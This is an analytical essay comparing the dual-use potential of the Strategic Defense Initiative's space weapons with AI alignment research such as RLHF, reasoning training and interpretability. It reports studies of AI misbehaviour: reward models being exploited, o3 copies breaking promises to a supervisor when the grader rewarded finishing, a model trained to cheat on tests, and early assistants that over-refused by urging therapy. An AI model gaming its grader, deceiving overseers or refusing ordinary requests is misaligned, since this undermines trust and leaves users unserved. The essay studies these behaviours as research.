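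Herzenberg probably underestimated one other loss, thermal blooming, in which a powerful beam heats the air it passes through and the heated air spreads the beam. She expected little blooming because only a few kilowatts would fall on each square centimeter, but her own example gives about 25 kilowatts per square centimeter directly below the satellite.

Cloud would block all of these lasers. English argued that an attacker could wait for a clear day but a defender could not. The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) called it ridiculous to wait for good weather in an age of fast missiles. English is right about an attack on one city or a few bases. For a first strike, Heritage has the better argument, because the attacker would need clear skies at the same time over all the important targets in a country as large as the Soviet Union.

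### Cities, silos and eyesight

The claim that SDI could burn cities came from inside the American defense establishment. Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli made it in *SDI: Defense or Retaliation?* (1985), a short study for R&D Associates, a think tank that had split off from the Rand Corporation. Latter was not opposed to nuclear weapons, and had introduced the idea of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The two men calculated how much heat a given number of orbiting lasers could deliver to the ground, allowing for diffraction and turbulence, and counted people's clothing among the things that might catch fire. They concluded that a Soviet laser system strong enough for missile defense could burn each American city in minutes and the whole country within hours. Only the threat of retaliation could deter such an attack, so SDI might replace nuclear deterrence with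 deterrence by laser.

Herzenberg worked through a similar case in more detail. She assumed 160 lasers of 20 megawatts, each able to fire for 150 seconds. At a range of 2,000 kilometers, starting each fire would take about 13 thousandths of a second, so one laser could heat more than 10,000 places in a single pass. For comparison, she estimated that a raid by some 700 bombers in the Second World War had set off the Hamburg firestorm from about 6,000 starting points. She thought that with about one laser for every major city, the smoke might even cool the climate, as a nuclear war could.

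There are three problems with this calculation:

- It uses figures for a hydrogen-fluoride laser, whose light wouldn't reach the city. Herzenberg says so herself, and used them because that laser had the best published data. Deuterium would largely fix this.
- It allows no time for aiming. The laser would have to hit about 70 places a second, whereas in missile defense it would move to a new target every 1.7 seconds. Within one city it would only have to turn through tiny angles, though, so it might manage by sweeping the beam.
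- It treats every place the laser heats as a fire. The figure of 80 joules comes from research on nuclear explosions, which heat everything flammable in a large area at once. A laser spot less than a meter wide would often land on stone, metal or wet ground.

The third problem seems the most serious, because it could cut the number of fires by a large and unknown factor.

 

A better-qualified group was more skeptical. In March 1986, Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin, three physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee, briefed the State Department on how SDI's weapons might attack targets on the ground. Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They judged lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. More likely targets were "soft" ones, such as parked aircraft and submarines in port. They thought the most potent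 use might be blinding soldiers or civilians over large areas, a point that troubled two of the paper's reviewers. The eye focuses light onto a small part of the retina, so damaging it takes far less energy than burning a roof. Overall, the committee concluded that attacking the ground with SDI's weapons was technically feasible but much less useful than using nuclear weapons.

A rough calculation supports the committee on silos. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, melting a gram of aluminum takes about 1,000 joules, so melting through a meter of it would take about 270 kilojoules per square centimeter. The 25-megawatt laser would need almost a minute and a half for each silo, even if the molten metal didn't block the beam. Fifteen such lasers would need more than two hours to melt through 1,400 silos, and Soviet commanders could launch their missiles long before then.

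Samuel Cohen, known as the father of the neutron bomb, wrote the Heritage Foundation's reply, subtitled "A Shield, Not a Sword". He dismissed Latter and Martinelli's study as seven tentative pages, quoted their warning that almost every statement in it needed further study, and pointed out that they hadn't estimated the cost. His best argument was that nuclear missiles could already do everything an offensive laser might do, and do it better. The Soviet Union could also protect its targets by burying, hardening or moving them.

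Some of Cohen's other arguments are weaker. He reasoned that if mirrors in space could reflect a laser beam without damage, the Soviets could put similar mirrors over their important targets. Mirrors might protect a few command posts if kept clean, but they wouldn't protect a city. He also argued that the United States couldn't launch a first strike because it had only 1,040 sufficiently accurate warheads and needed about 4,200, or three for each Soviet land-based missile. But by his own count, two types of Soviet missile carried 5,240 warheads, and the Office of Technology Assessment had counted only 638 missiles of those types, so the United States could have aimed more than one accurate warhead at each. Cohen overestimated how many warheads a first strike required, but that doesn't show that one would have succeeded, because Soviet submarines would still have survived.

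Near the end, Cohen also conceded that SDI's technologies showed considerable promise for conventional war, and suggested using orbiting lasers or fast projectiles against aircraft, communications systems and regional command centers. These are soft targets, much like the committee's. They also resemble the command and communications targets that Soviet scientists described in their published 1984 report, although Cohen was considering a regional war outside the Soviet Union.

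### Satellites

Satellites are much easier targets than warheads. A warhead has to be tough enough to survive re-entry, it may arrive among hundreds of others and many decoys, and the defender has only minutes to find it. A satellite is more fragile and follows a path that an attacker can calculate in advance, and the attacker can choose when to shoot. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) concluded that even a poor missile defense would probably be excellent at attacking satellites.

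The atmosphere doesn't protect satellites either. Hydrogen-fluoride lasers, X-ray lasers and particle beams could all have attacked targets in orbit, even though none could have reached a city. According to the office's 1984 paper, an X-ray laser too weak to stop missiles would still make a potent anti-satellite weapon. PLRC, an advocacy group, adds that radars built for missile defense can also track objects in space. Satellite owners can harden their satellites, move them, launch spares or surround them with decoys, so PLRC goes too far in claiming that satellites have no countermeasures.

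Interceptor rockets provide the firmest evidence, because the United States has used one to destroy a satellite. The 1985 study had already identified the type of interceptor tested in the Army's 1984 Homing Overlay Experiment, a missile-defense test, as having some inherent ability to attack satellites. On 21 February 2008, the United States destroyed a malfunctioning spy satellite, USA-193, with a Standard Missile 3, a Navy missile-defense interceptor (The Black Vault, 2015). The satellite was in a very low orbit and about to fall to Earth, and the Navy had to modify the missile first. The shootdown proves that an interceptor can destroy a low satellite, but not that it can reach the higher orbits that many early-warning and communications satellites use.

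This threat was real but not unique to SDI. Reagan's 1982 space policy had already called for an anti-satellite weapon as soon as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. The Soviet Union also depended less on its satellites than the United States did. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviets could use landlines for many of their military communications and were better at replacing satellites lost in action.

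The office was more worried about what would happen if both sides put such weapons in orbit. The weapons best suited to a surprise attack would be based in space, where similar weapons could destroy them. In a crisis, each side might fear losing its weapons unless it fired first. That fear would be a reason to attack early even if neither side had a working shield or could hit targets on the ground.

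### Brilliant Pebbles and Golden Dome

SDI's shift from beams to rockets that destroy a missile by colliding with it didn't settle whether the shield would work. In a press clipping from the Reagan Library (2025), John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said that physicists had shown SDI's long-term prospects were dim, and that a study from the Livermore laboratory had now shown its short-term prospects were dim too. He added that Livermore worked on lasers and had an interest in criticizing the competition. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment also found major uncertainties about the cost, effectiveness and survivability of a defense based on such rockets.

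Brilliant Pebbles, the best-known version of SDI, posed no threat to targets on the ground because its small interceptors were designed to hit missiles high above the Earth and could not survive the fall through the atmosphere. The Heritage Foundation's paper, written before SDI adopted Brilliant Pebbles, adds that interceptors of this general kind make poor ground-attack weapons because air drag would ruin their accuracy and because finding a hidden or hardened target on the ground takes different sensors from finding a rocket in flight.

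The Los Angeles Times article disagreed about interceptors in general, arguing that a 450-pound rocket designed to launch an 11-pound interceptor could, with some changes, send a re-entry vehicle of 200 pounds or more to Earth, where it would hit like a large meteorite. At an orbital speed of 8 kilometers per second, 200 pounds carries about as much energy as 0.7 tons of TNT, and air drag would reduce that. It could wreck an early-warning radar, which would matter in a first strike, but it couldn't destroy a city. Its builders would also have to design and test it as a different vehicle from the interceptor.

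Space-based interceptors returned to American policy in January 2025, when President Trump ordered work on the missile-defense program now called Golden Dome. The plan included large numbers of interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles soon after launch. In a joint statement that May, Russia and China called the program deeply destabilizing and objected to putting interceptors in orbit. They also accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons, a link that was the basis of the ABM Treaty. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the program had a strongly offensive character and would risk turning space into a battlefield.

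Physics supports the complaint about space, but it would not support a fear of attacks on the ground if the interceptors resemble Brilliant Pebbles. The need to keep interceptors close to every launch site also makes such a system better suited to attacking satellites. In one of the Office of Technology Assessment's examples from 1984, only about one in 24 of the satellites carrying interceptors would be in position to stop Soviet missiles at launch. The others would still be passing near other countries' satellites in low orbit.

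| Component | Defensive use | Offensive use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-fluoride laser in orbit | Burn through rising missiles | Satellites, but not ground targets | Strong on the physics, though nobody built one powerful enough |
| Deuterium-fluoride laser in orbit, or ground-based laser with mirrors in space | Burn through rising missiles | Satellites, parked aircraft, ships in port and eyesight; possibly fires in cities | Moderate for soft targets, from the Academy committee; weak for burning whole cities |
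| X-ray laser and neutral particle beam | Damage missiles above the atmosphere | Satellites, but not ground targets | Strong on the physics, though neither became a weapon |
| Nuclear microwave device | Unclear | Electronics over a large area | Weak, resting on designers' forecasts |
| Interceptor rockets, including Brilliant Pebbles | Collide with missiles or warheads | Low satellites; ground targets only with a different vehicle | Very strong for low satellites, from the 2008 shootdown; weak for the ground |
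| Tracking radars and sensors | Find and follow missiles | Help aim anti-satellite weapons | Moderate, from Office of Technology Assessment and PLRC |

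## How learning from human feedback made AI models more useful

The effects of RLHF are easier to judge than those of SDI's weapons. Most of those weapons never existed, so physicists had to estimate what they could do, whereas AI companies have used RLHF for years and have tested the same models with and without it. RLHF made models much more useful to ordinary people but did much less for those who already knew how to get good answers from a model, which suggests that it mostly drew out ability the models already had.

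### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably do what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, probably because assignments on web pages often come in lists. A model of the same size wrote the story after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

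OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT and produced them in three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
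3. The researchers trained the first model further, so that it produced answers the reward model scored highly.

Step 3 needs no new human ratings, because the reward model stands in for the raters and can score any number of answers.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

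For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, which gives a predicted 82 percent chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, in which case training moves the scores in B's favor. Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over every pair in a ranking, which means six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

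Step 3 then maximizes the average value of this expression:

r(answer) − β × ln(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p₀ is the probability that the model gave to the answer before step 3, and p is the probability it gives now. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its size. The reward model's scores are reliable only for answers fairly similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty, training could produce strange answers that score well but that no one would like.

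Maximizing this expression multiplies the original odds of answer A against answer B to the same request by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the original model gave A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent, and β is 0.5. With the scores above, the odds of A rise about 20-fold, from 1:9 to roughly 2.2:1, so A appears 69 percent of the time.

### Drawing out ability or adding it

In that example, the model could already produce a good answer, and training made that answer common. Researchers call this eliciting an ability, as opposed to adding one, which would let the model produce good answers it couldn't produce before. The difference matters for the comparison with SDI because added ability would let the model's owner do things that were impossible before, whereas a patient user of the base model could get most of what RLHF elicits by writing better prompts or sorting through many answers.

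Language models give almost every possible answer some tiny probability, and under the formula, training can raise that probability enormously. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same difference in scores multiplies the odds by about 3.3 million, so an answer that the original model gave once in a million tries would appear 77 percent of the time. Most people would call that a new ability, although the formula seems to support elicitation in that an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

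In practice, the obstacle is finding the answer. The model learns from answers it produces during training, and an answer it produces once in a million tries would probably never come up and be rewarded.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, found some evidence that RLHF changes a model only modestly. Their penalty for moving away from the original model was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary. Even so, for much of the training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point (the average of the logarithm in the penalty), as one would expect from small adjustments to the original model. They tentatively suggested that this pattern marks the stage at which RLHF only focuses a model on things it already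 does. They also called the question of whether RLHF teaches new skills subtle and perhaps ill-defined.

### What early tests found

In the best-known result from InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of good behavior, so the prompt removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead over an even split.

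The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models.

The raters' preference for the small model's answers doesn't mean that it was smarter than the large one. They judged which answer they would rather have, and people would rather have an answer to their question than a list of French writing assignments, however many facts the large model could have recalled. More than half of the requests asked for writing or ideas, so the test is weak evidence of skill at hard problems. InstructGPT was an alignment project that aimed largely at usefulness from the beginning. When the contractors rated answers for training, they put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, although the researchers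 asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

The goals of safety and usefulness were sometimes hard to tell apart. An invented fact in a summary, for example, is both a safety problem and a product defect. On tasks such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on standard questions about general knowledge, common sense and science. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. It raised the scores of the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, when the test gave no worked examples, and left them about the same when it did. These results partly supported an earlier paper. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell,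 Bai and colleagues, 2021) had found, using simpler methods, that alignment helped more as models grew and didn't hurt the performance of large ones.

RLHF may have helped large models more partly because almost all the human feedback came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters, and so suited large models best. But RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming, even though the feedback contained no code. The researchers presumed this was because the models had become better at following instructions in general.

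OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the clearest evidence against the idea that RLHF adds new ability. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and some of the changes were large. The score on one high-school mathematics competition rose from 20 to 32 percent, while the score on an economics exam fell from 90 to 77 percent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from its original training on text.

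The near-equal averages partly result from how OpenAI set up the test. Every multiple-choice prompt included a similar question with a sample explanation, so the base model had a pattern to copy. OpenAI left written answers out of this comparison because how it collected them probably favored a model that follows instructions. Leaving them out is fair if the aim is to measure knowledge, but RLHF was mostly meant to make models follow instructions.

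When the base model got help from examples, the benefit of RLHF shrank in the InstructGPT tests and vanished in Anthropic's. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported only a comparison with examples, which showed almost no benefit:

| Test | Base model without examples | Base model with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, largest models | Raters preferred the RLHF model 85 percent of the time | Raters preferred it 71 percent of the time |
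| Bai and colleagues, two largest models | RLHF raised scores | RLHF left scores about the same |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on exams | Not reported | 73.7 percent before RLHF, 74.0 percent after |

This is what one would expect if RLHF mainly drew out ability the base model already had. An example in the prompt shows a base model what kind of answer to give, and RLHF trains the model to give that kind of answer without needing an example in each request. But the 71 percent preference shows that examples don't provide all the benefit of RLHF, and a customer who has never heard of a base model wouldn't know to include them.

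### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers have long worried about an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is high, developers have a reason to skip alignment.

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their models' scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reversed most of the drop by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning step. The revised model beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests.

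Anthropic's results suggested that large models gained capability from learning from human feedback rather than losing it. Some alignment researchers now hope for methods with a negative alignment tax, where making a system safer would make it more capable. Companies would then adopt those methods out of self-interest.

One objection is that measures of usefulness and alignment overlap. A base model that doesn't follow requests scores badly on both, so any method that gets it to follow them will appear to improve both. Another objection is that making current models more useful doesn't make a safe superintelligence easier to build than a dangerous one.

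A more practical objection is that RLHF combines two kinds of training that a developer can separate. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, which shows how often the two conflict. Some of their early assistants, trained too heavily on harmlessness, told users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

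Training for harmlessness therefore makes models less useful, and most of the gain from human feedback probably comes from training for helpfulness. A developer who cared only about power could keep the helpfulness training and drop the rest. This would still be alignment in the sense used here, because a system that does whatever its developer asks is acting as its developer intends.

### From human raters to automatic checks

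Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and gives a reward of 1 if so and 0 if not.

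This closely resembles step 3 of RLHF, but uses an automatic check instead of the reward model. Some of the algorithms are the same. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant both used proximal policy optimization, which limits how much each update can change the model. It is also one of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compare for reasoning.

RLHF is related to the later training of models to reason, but the connection is easy to exaggerate. Proximal policy optimization is a general method published before anyone used RLHF on large language models. The reward in reasoning training comes from answer keys and software tests, not from human judgments of what is helpful or safe, and hardly anyone would call that alignment. RLHF did show that reinforcement learning could improve a large language model at low cost, though how much that encouraged the later work is a matter of opinion.

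Researchers have argued about elicitation here too, with better tools. Yue and colleagues let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. This separates what a model can do from what it usually does. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem on any one try. Its chance of at least one success in 128 tries is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92 percent. Suppose training then produces a model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the others. The trained model would solve far more problems than the base model with one try (60 percent versus 2 percent), but fewer with 128 tries (60 percent versus about 92 percent).

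The researchers compared base and trained models, including several with between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more in 128 tries than its trained version did.

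Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a grade-school problem set. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the questions it solved, and the trained model did so for 23. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's output did add new reasoning.

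Two papers from 2026 reach a different conclusion. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models still early in their training on text. Scores rose both when the models had one try at each problem and when they had 32, which the study interprets as expanding what the models could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model when the problems come in a planned order.

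These results conflict less than they seem to. A test with 32 tries can't rule out that a base model would catch up after several hundred. A half-trained model also has more left to learn. And *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with higher scores before reinforcement learning generally had higher scores after it, so even there the result depended on what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues, meanwhile, tested fairly small models and said that training at larger scale, or with many steps of interaction, might overcome the limit they had found. AI companies have since scaled this training up enormously, so a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

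A model that succeeds once in 128 tries is useful only to someone who can check 128 answers. That may be easy when the answers are computer programs with good tests, but it's very hard when they are legal briefs or military plans. For such work, elicitation that turns a rare success into a usual one can be as useful as a new ability.

### Training a model to please its grader

The reward in all these methods is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and it can be wrong. In one example from Bai and colleagues, an assistant that admitted it didn't know how American presidential elections work scored far below one that gave a fluent explanation containing errors. Reinforcement learning can exploit mistakes like this. To look for them, the researchers split their comparisons in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained an assistant against only one of the models. After about 150,000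 training samples, the two models' scores began to diverge, with the one used in training giving the higher scores.

More capable models may go further and reason about the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

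The researchers tested whether changing what a model "believes" about its grader would also change its behavior. They took copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One version of the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

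Each model then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and couldn't finish without using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
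| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The copy from late in training looked very honest when, according to the documents, the grader favored honesty, so an ordinary test that rewarded honesty might have been reassuring. The researchers also ran 14 programming tests. Most of the tasks raised a question of honesty or ethics, but the researchers scored only harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Copies from later in training again sided more with the grader on average, while their responses to other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

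These results call for caution because the evidence comes from one training run, most of the tasks were short, and the increase was clear on some programming tests but mixed on others. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, although the researchers examined several alternative explanations and none accounted for the trend. As a check, they applied the method to a different model before and after Redwood Research, another safety group, trained it in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points before that training and 86 after.

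Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning for capability, which isn't RLHF, and their paper doesn't show how o3's performance changed during training. But Yue and colleagues found that this general kind of training raises accuracy on a single try. It's reasonable to infer from the two papers that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable and less trustworthy in the same run. RLHF has the same basic weakness, because the reward model that grades the outputs can be wrong.

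A training method can therefore add capability even if it fails at alignment. A rival might doubt that the method makes AI safe and still worry about what the trained model can do, just as Sagdeyev thought the SDI shield would let missiles through and still worried about it.

### Whether RLHF research sped AI up

A capability externality is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable. The example alignment researchers argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early on, researchers used it to train simulated robots and to play Atari games. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, has defended the research against critics who think it did more harm than good.

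The critics' main evidence is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT, and the critics argue that this work let OpenAI release ChatGPT much sooner. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete much harder and drew many billions of dollars into AI. The GPT-4 exam results don't refute this argument, because a method that adds no knowledge can still attract money by making a product pleasant to use, and that money can pay for more capable models later.

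One of Christiano's answers is that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. The InstructGPT results only partly support this. Imitation improved greatly on GPT-3, but raters preferred the full RLHF model to the imitation-trained one 73 percent of the time. The RLHF answers may still have been only slightly better, because that figure measures how often raters preferred them, not how strongly.

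He also attributes the excitement more to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to everyone than to the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before then and had used it for research with almost no publicity. The dates support him, since Bai and colleagues described their assistant in April 2022, when raters already preferred its answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time. Still, the release could hardly have caused such excitement if ChatGPT had responded to requests for stories by producing more writing assignments.

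Christiano also argues more generally that safety research does little to speed up AI progress. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1 percent. Even a tenth more people working directly on capability might add only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. He offers these as rough guesses that the facts of a particular case could overturn. His critics think RLHF is such a case because every major company adopted it, so an average over all safety research is a poor guide to its effect.

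Christiano thinks it was close to certain that companies would have done RLHF anyway, partly because of conversations he had at OpenAI before he began the work. He regards RLHF as the simple idea of choosing what you care about and training the model to do it. Google's LaMDA, a chatbot project from the same period, offers some independent support, since it used human ratings to improve dialogue without reinforcement learning. Companies would also have found it hard to overlook for long a method that used under 2 percent of GPT-3's computing and pleased customers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

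But Christiano rejects the conclusion that the research made no difference. Most discoveries only make something happen sooner, and he says that this matters a great deal. He also accepts that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work. The disagreement is about how much time RLHF research saved, which nobody has measured. A few months to a year or two seems more plausible than many years, because the method was simple and cheap and many companies were working on chatbots.

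Christiano thinks people worried about safety probably sped AI up more in another way, by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. He doesn't count that as a side effect of safety research, because they were advancing capability on purpose.

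## Which other alignment methods also add capability

RLHF is an extreme case because making models useful was a goal from the start. Most other safety work is further from product development and adds less capability, and some of it probably adds none.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, describes three ways safety work can serve other purposes. First, some methods, such as RLHF, are directly dual-use. Second, developers can repurpose other tools. For example, they could take a test of whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks and use it to train the system to do so. Third, discoveries about how models work can lead to more efficient designs. RAND gives no case of the second and mentions only "a few cases" of the third without naming them, but documented examples of both exist.

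### Aligning a model with a censor

RAND calls RLHF dual-use because it can train a model toward any values, whether freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. That is different from making the model more capable. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and they give cases from three stages at which a developer controls a model:

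- **Filtering the training text.** This is expensive, but a model can't repeat what it never read. Chinese AI companies reportedly use keyword lists to remove politically "problematic" material.
- **Training the model's preferences.** China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
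- **Controlling the model in use.** Hidden instructions and output filters are cheap and quick to change. Changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, apparently moved its answers toward his political views. One of them, to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler.

Many of these cases come from press reports, but there are enough of them to make the general claim convincing. Preference training can make a domestic model repeat the ruling party's views, which a ban on foreign models wouldn't do. This answers an objection that Ball and Hackemann consider, that governments don't need alignment methods to censor AI because they can ban foreign models, as China has.

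Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with written principles instead of human ratings, has a similar problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that Anthropic's researchers conceded the method would also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Filtering removes knowledge and refusal training narrows what a model will do, so neither gives a model new abilities. A foreign government has little reason to fear a chatbot that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre with Chinese users. But one country's censorship can affect models built in another. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. This looks like a side effect of domestic censorship, but a government could also cause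 it on purpose.

### Tests that become training

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Safety researchers use them to test whether AI systems have dangerous hacking skills. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an environment in which models get better at these challenges by practicing. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models for these challenges without running the practice systems, and for a time its results were the best of any open-source model.

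So, as RAND argues, the same kind of task can serve as a test and as training. But safety testing didn't necessarily cause the training. Hackers held capture-the-flag contests for decades before anyone gave the challenges to a language model, so anyone who wanted to train an AI hacker already had plenty of material.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests are unlikely to advance AI directly but may do so indirectly. A difficult test gives developers a target, and someone trying to build a dangerous system could use it to measure progress. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and these can be useful outside the test. Capability researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the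 instruction into some reasoning models. This shows how valuable a testing technique might be, but not that safety testers have produced one.

### From induction heads to Hyena

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers, largely in the hope of checking that it is safe. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that use information from earlier text. It found that some, called induction heads, complete repeated patterns.

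Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer marks each item with the one before it, so C is marked as following B. At the final B, the induction head finds the item with that mark, C, and predicts that C comes next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments that disabled induction heads confirmed that the heads help small models learn from their prompts, but the mechanism in larger models is more complicated. Anthropic called its own evidence on large models preliminary and indirect.

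In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used this kind of research to design a replacement for attention that needs less computing. Attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with every other token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. The researchers used small tasks from interpretability research, including induction and recall, to identify which properties of attention mattered. With their design, Hyena, doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters predicted text as well as a standard model and needed 20 percent less computing to train. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimized version of attention.

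Poli and colleagues acknowledge the influence themselves, which is good evidence that research with a safety motive can contribute to a more capable design. It is much weaker evidence that the contribution was large, because their model was about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. The designers might also have arrived at much the same tasks anyway, since *Zoology* (2023), which calls this use of interpretability "mechanistic design", cites similar recall tests from as early as 2014.

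RAND notes that more efficient designs are no safer but do help developers with less hardware, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. Published alignment research that also improves efficiency could therefore narrow a leader's advantage.

### What "Safetywashing" measured

These examples show that safety work can add capability, but not how often it does. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied the related question of whether safety tests measure anything besides capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, proposed MAIM the following year.

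The researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

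| What the safety test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Difficult questions used in research on scalable oversight | 78 and 89 percent |
| Knowledge of moral norms | 82 percent |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| Giving answers that people or AI graders prefer | 62 and 79 percent |
| Calibration error | 20 percent |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −37 to 33 percent |
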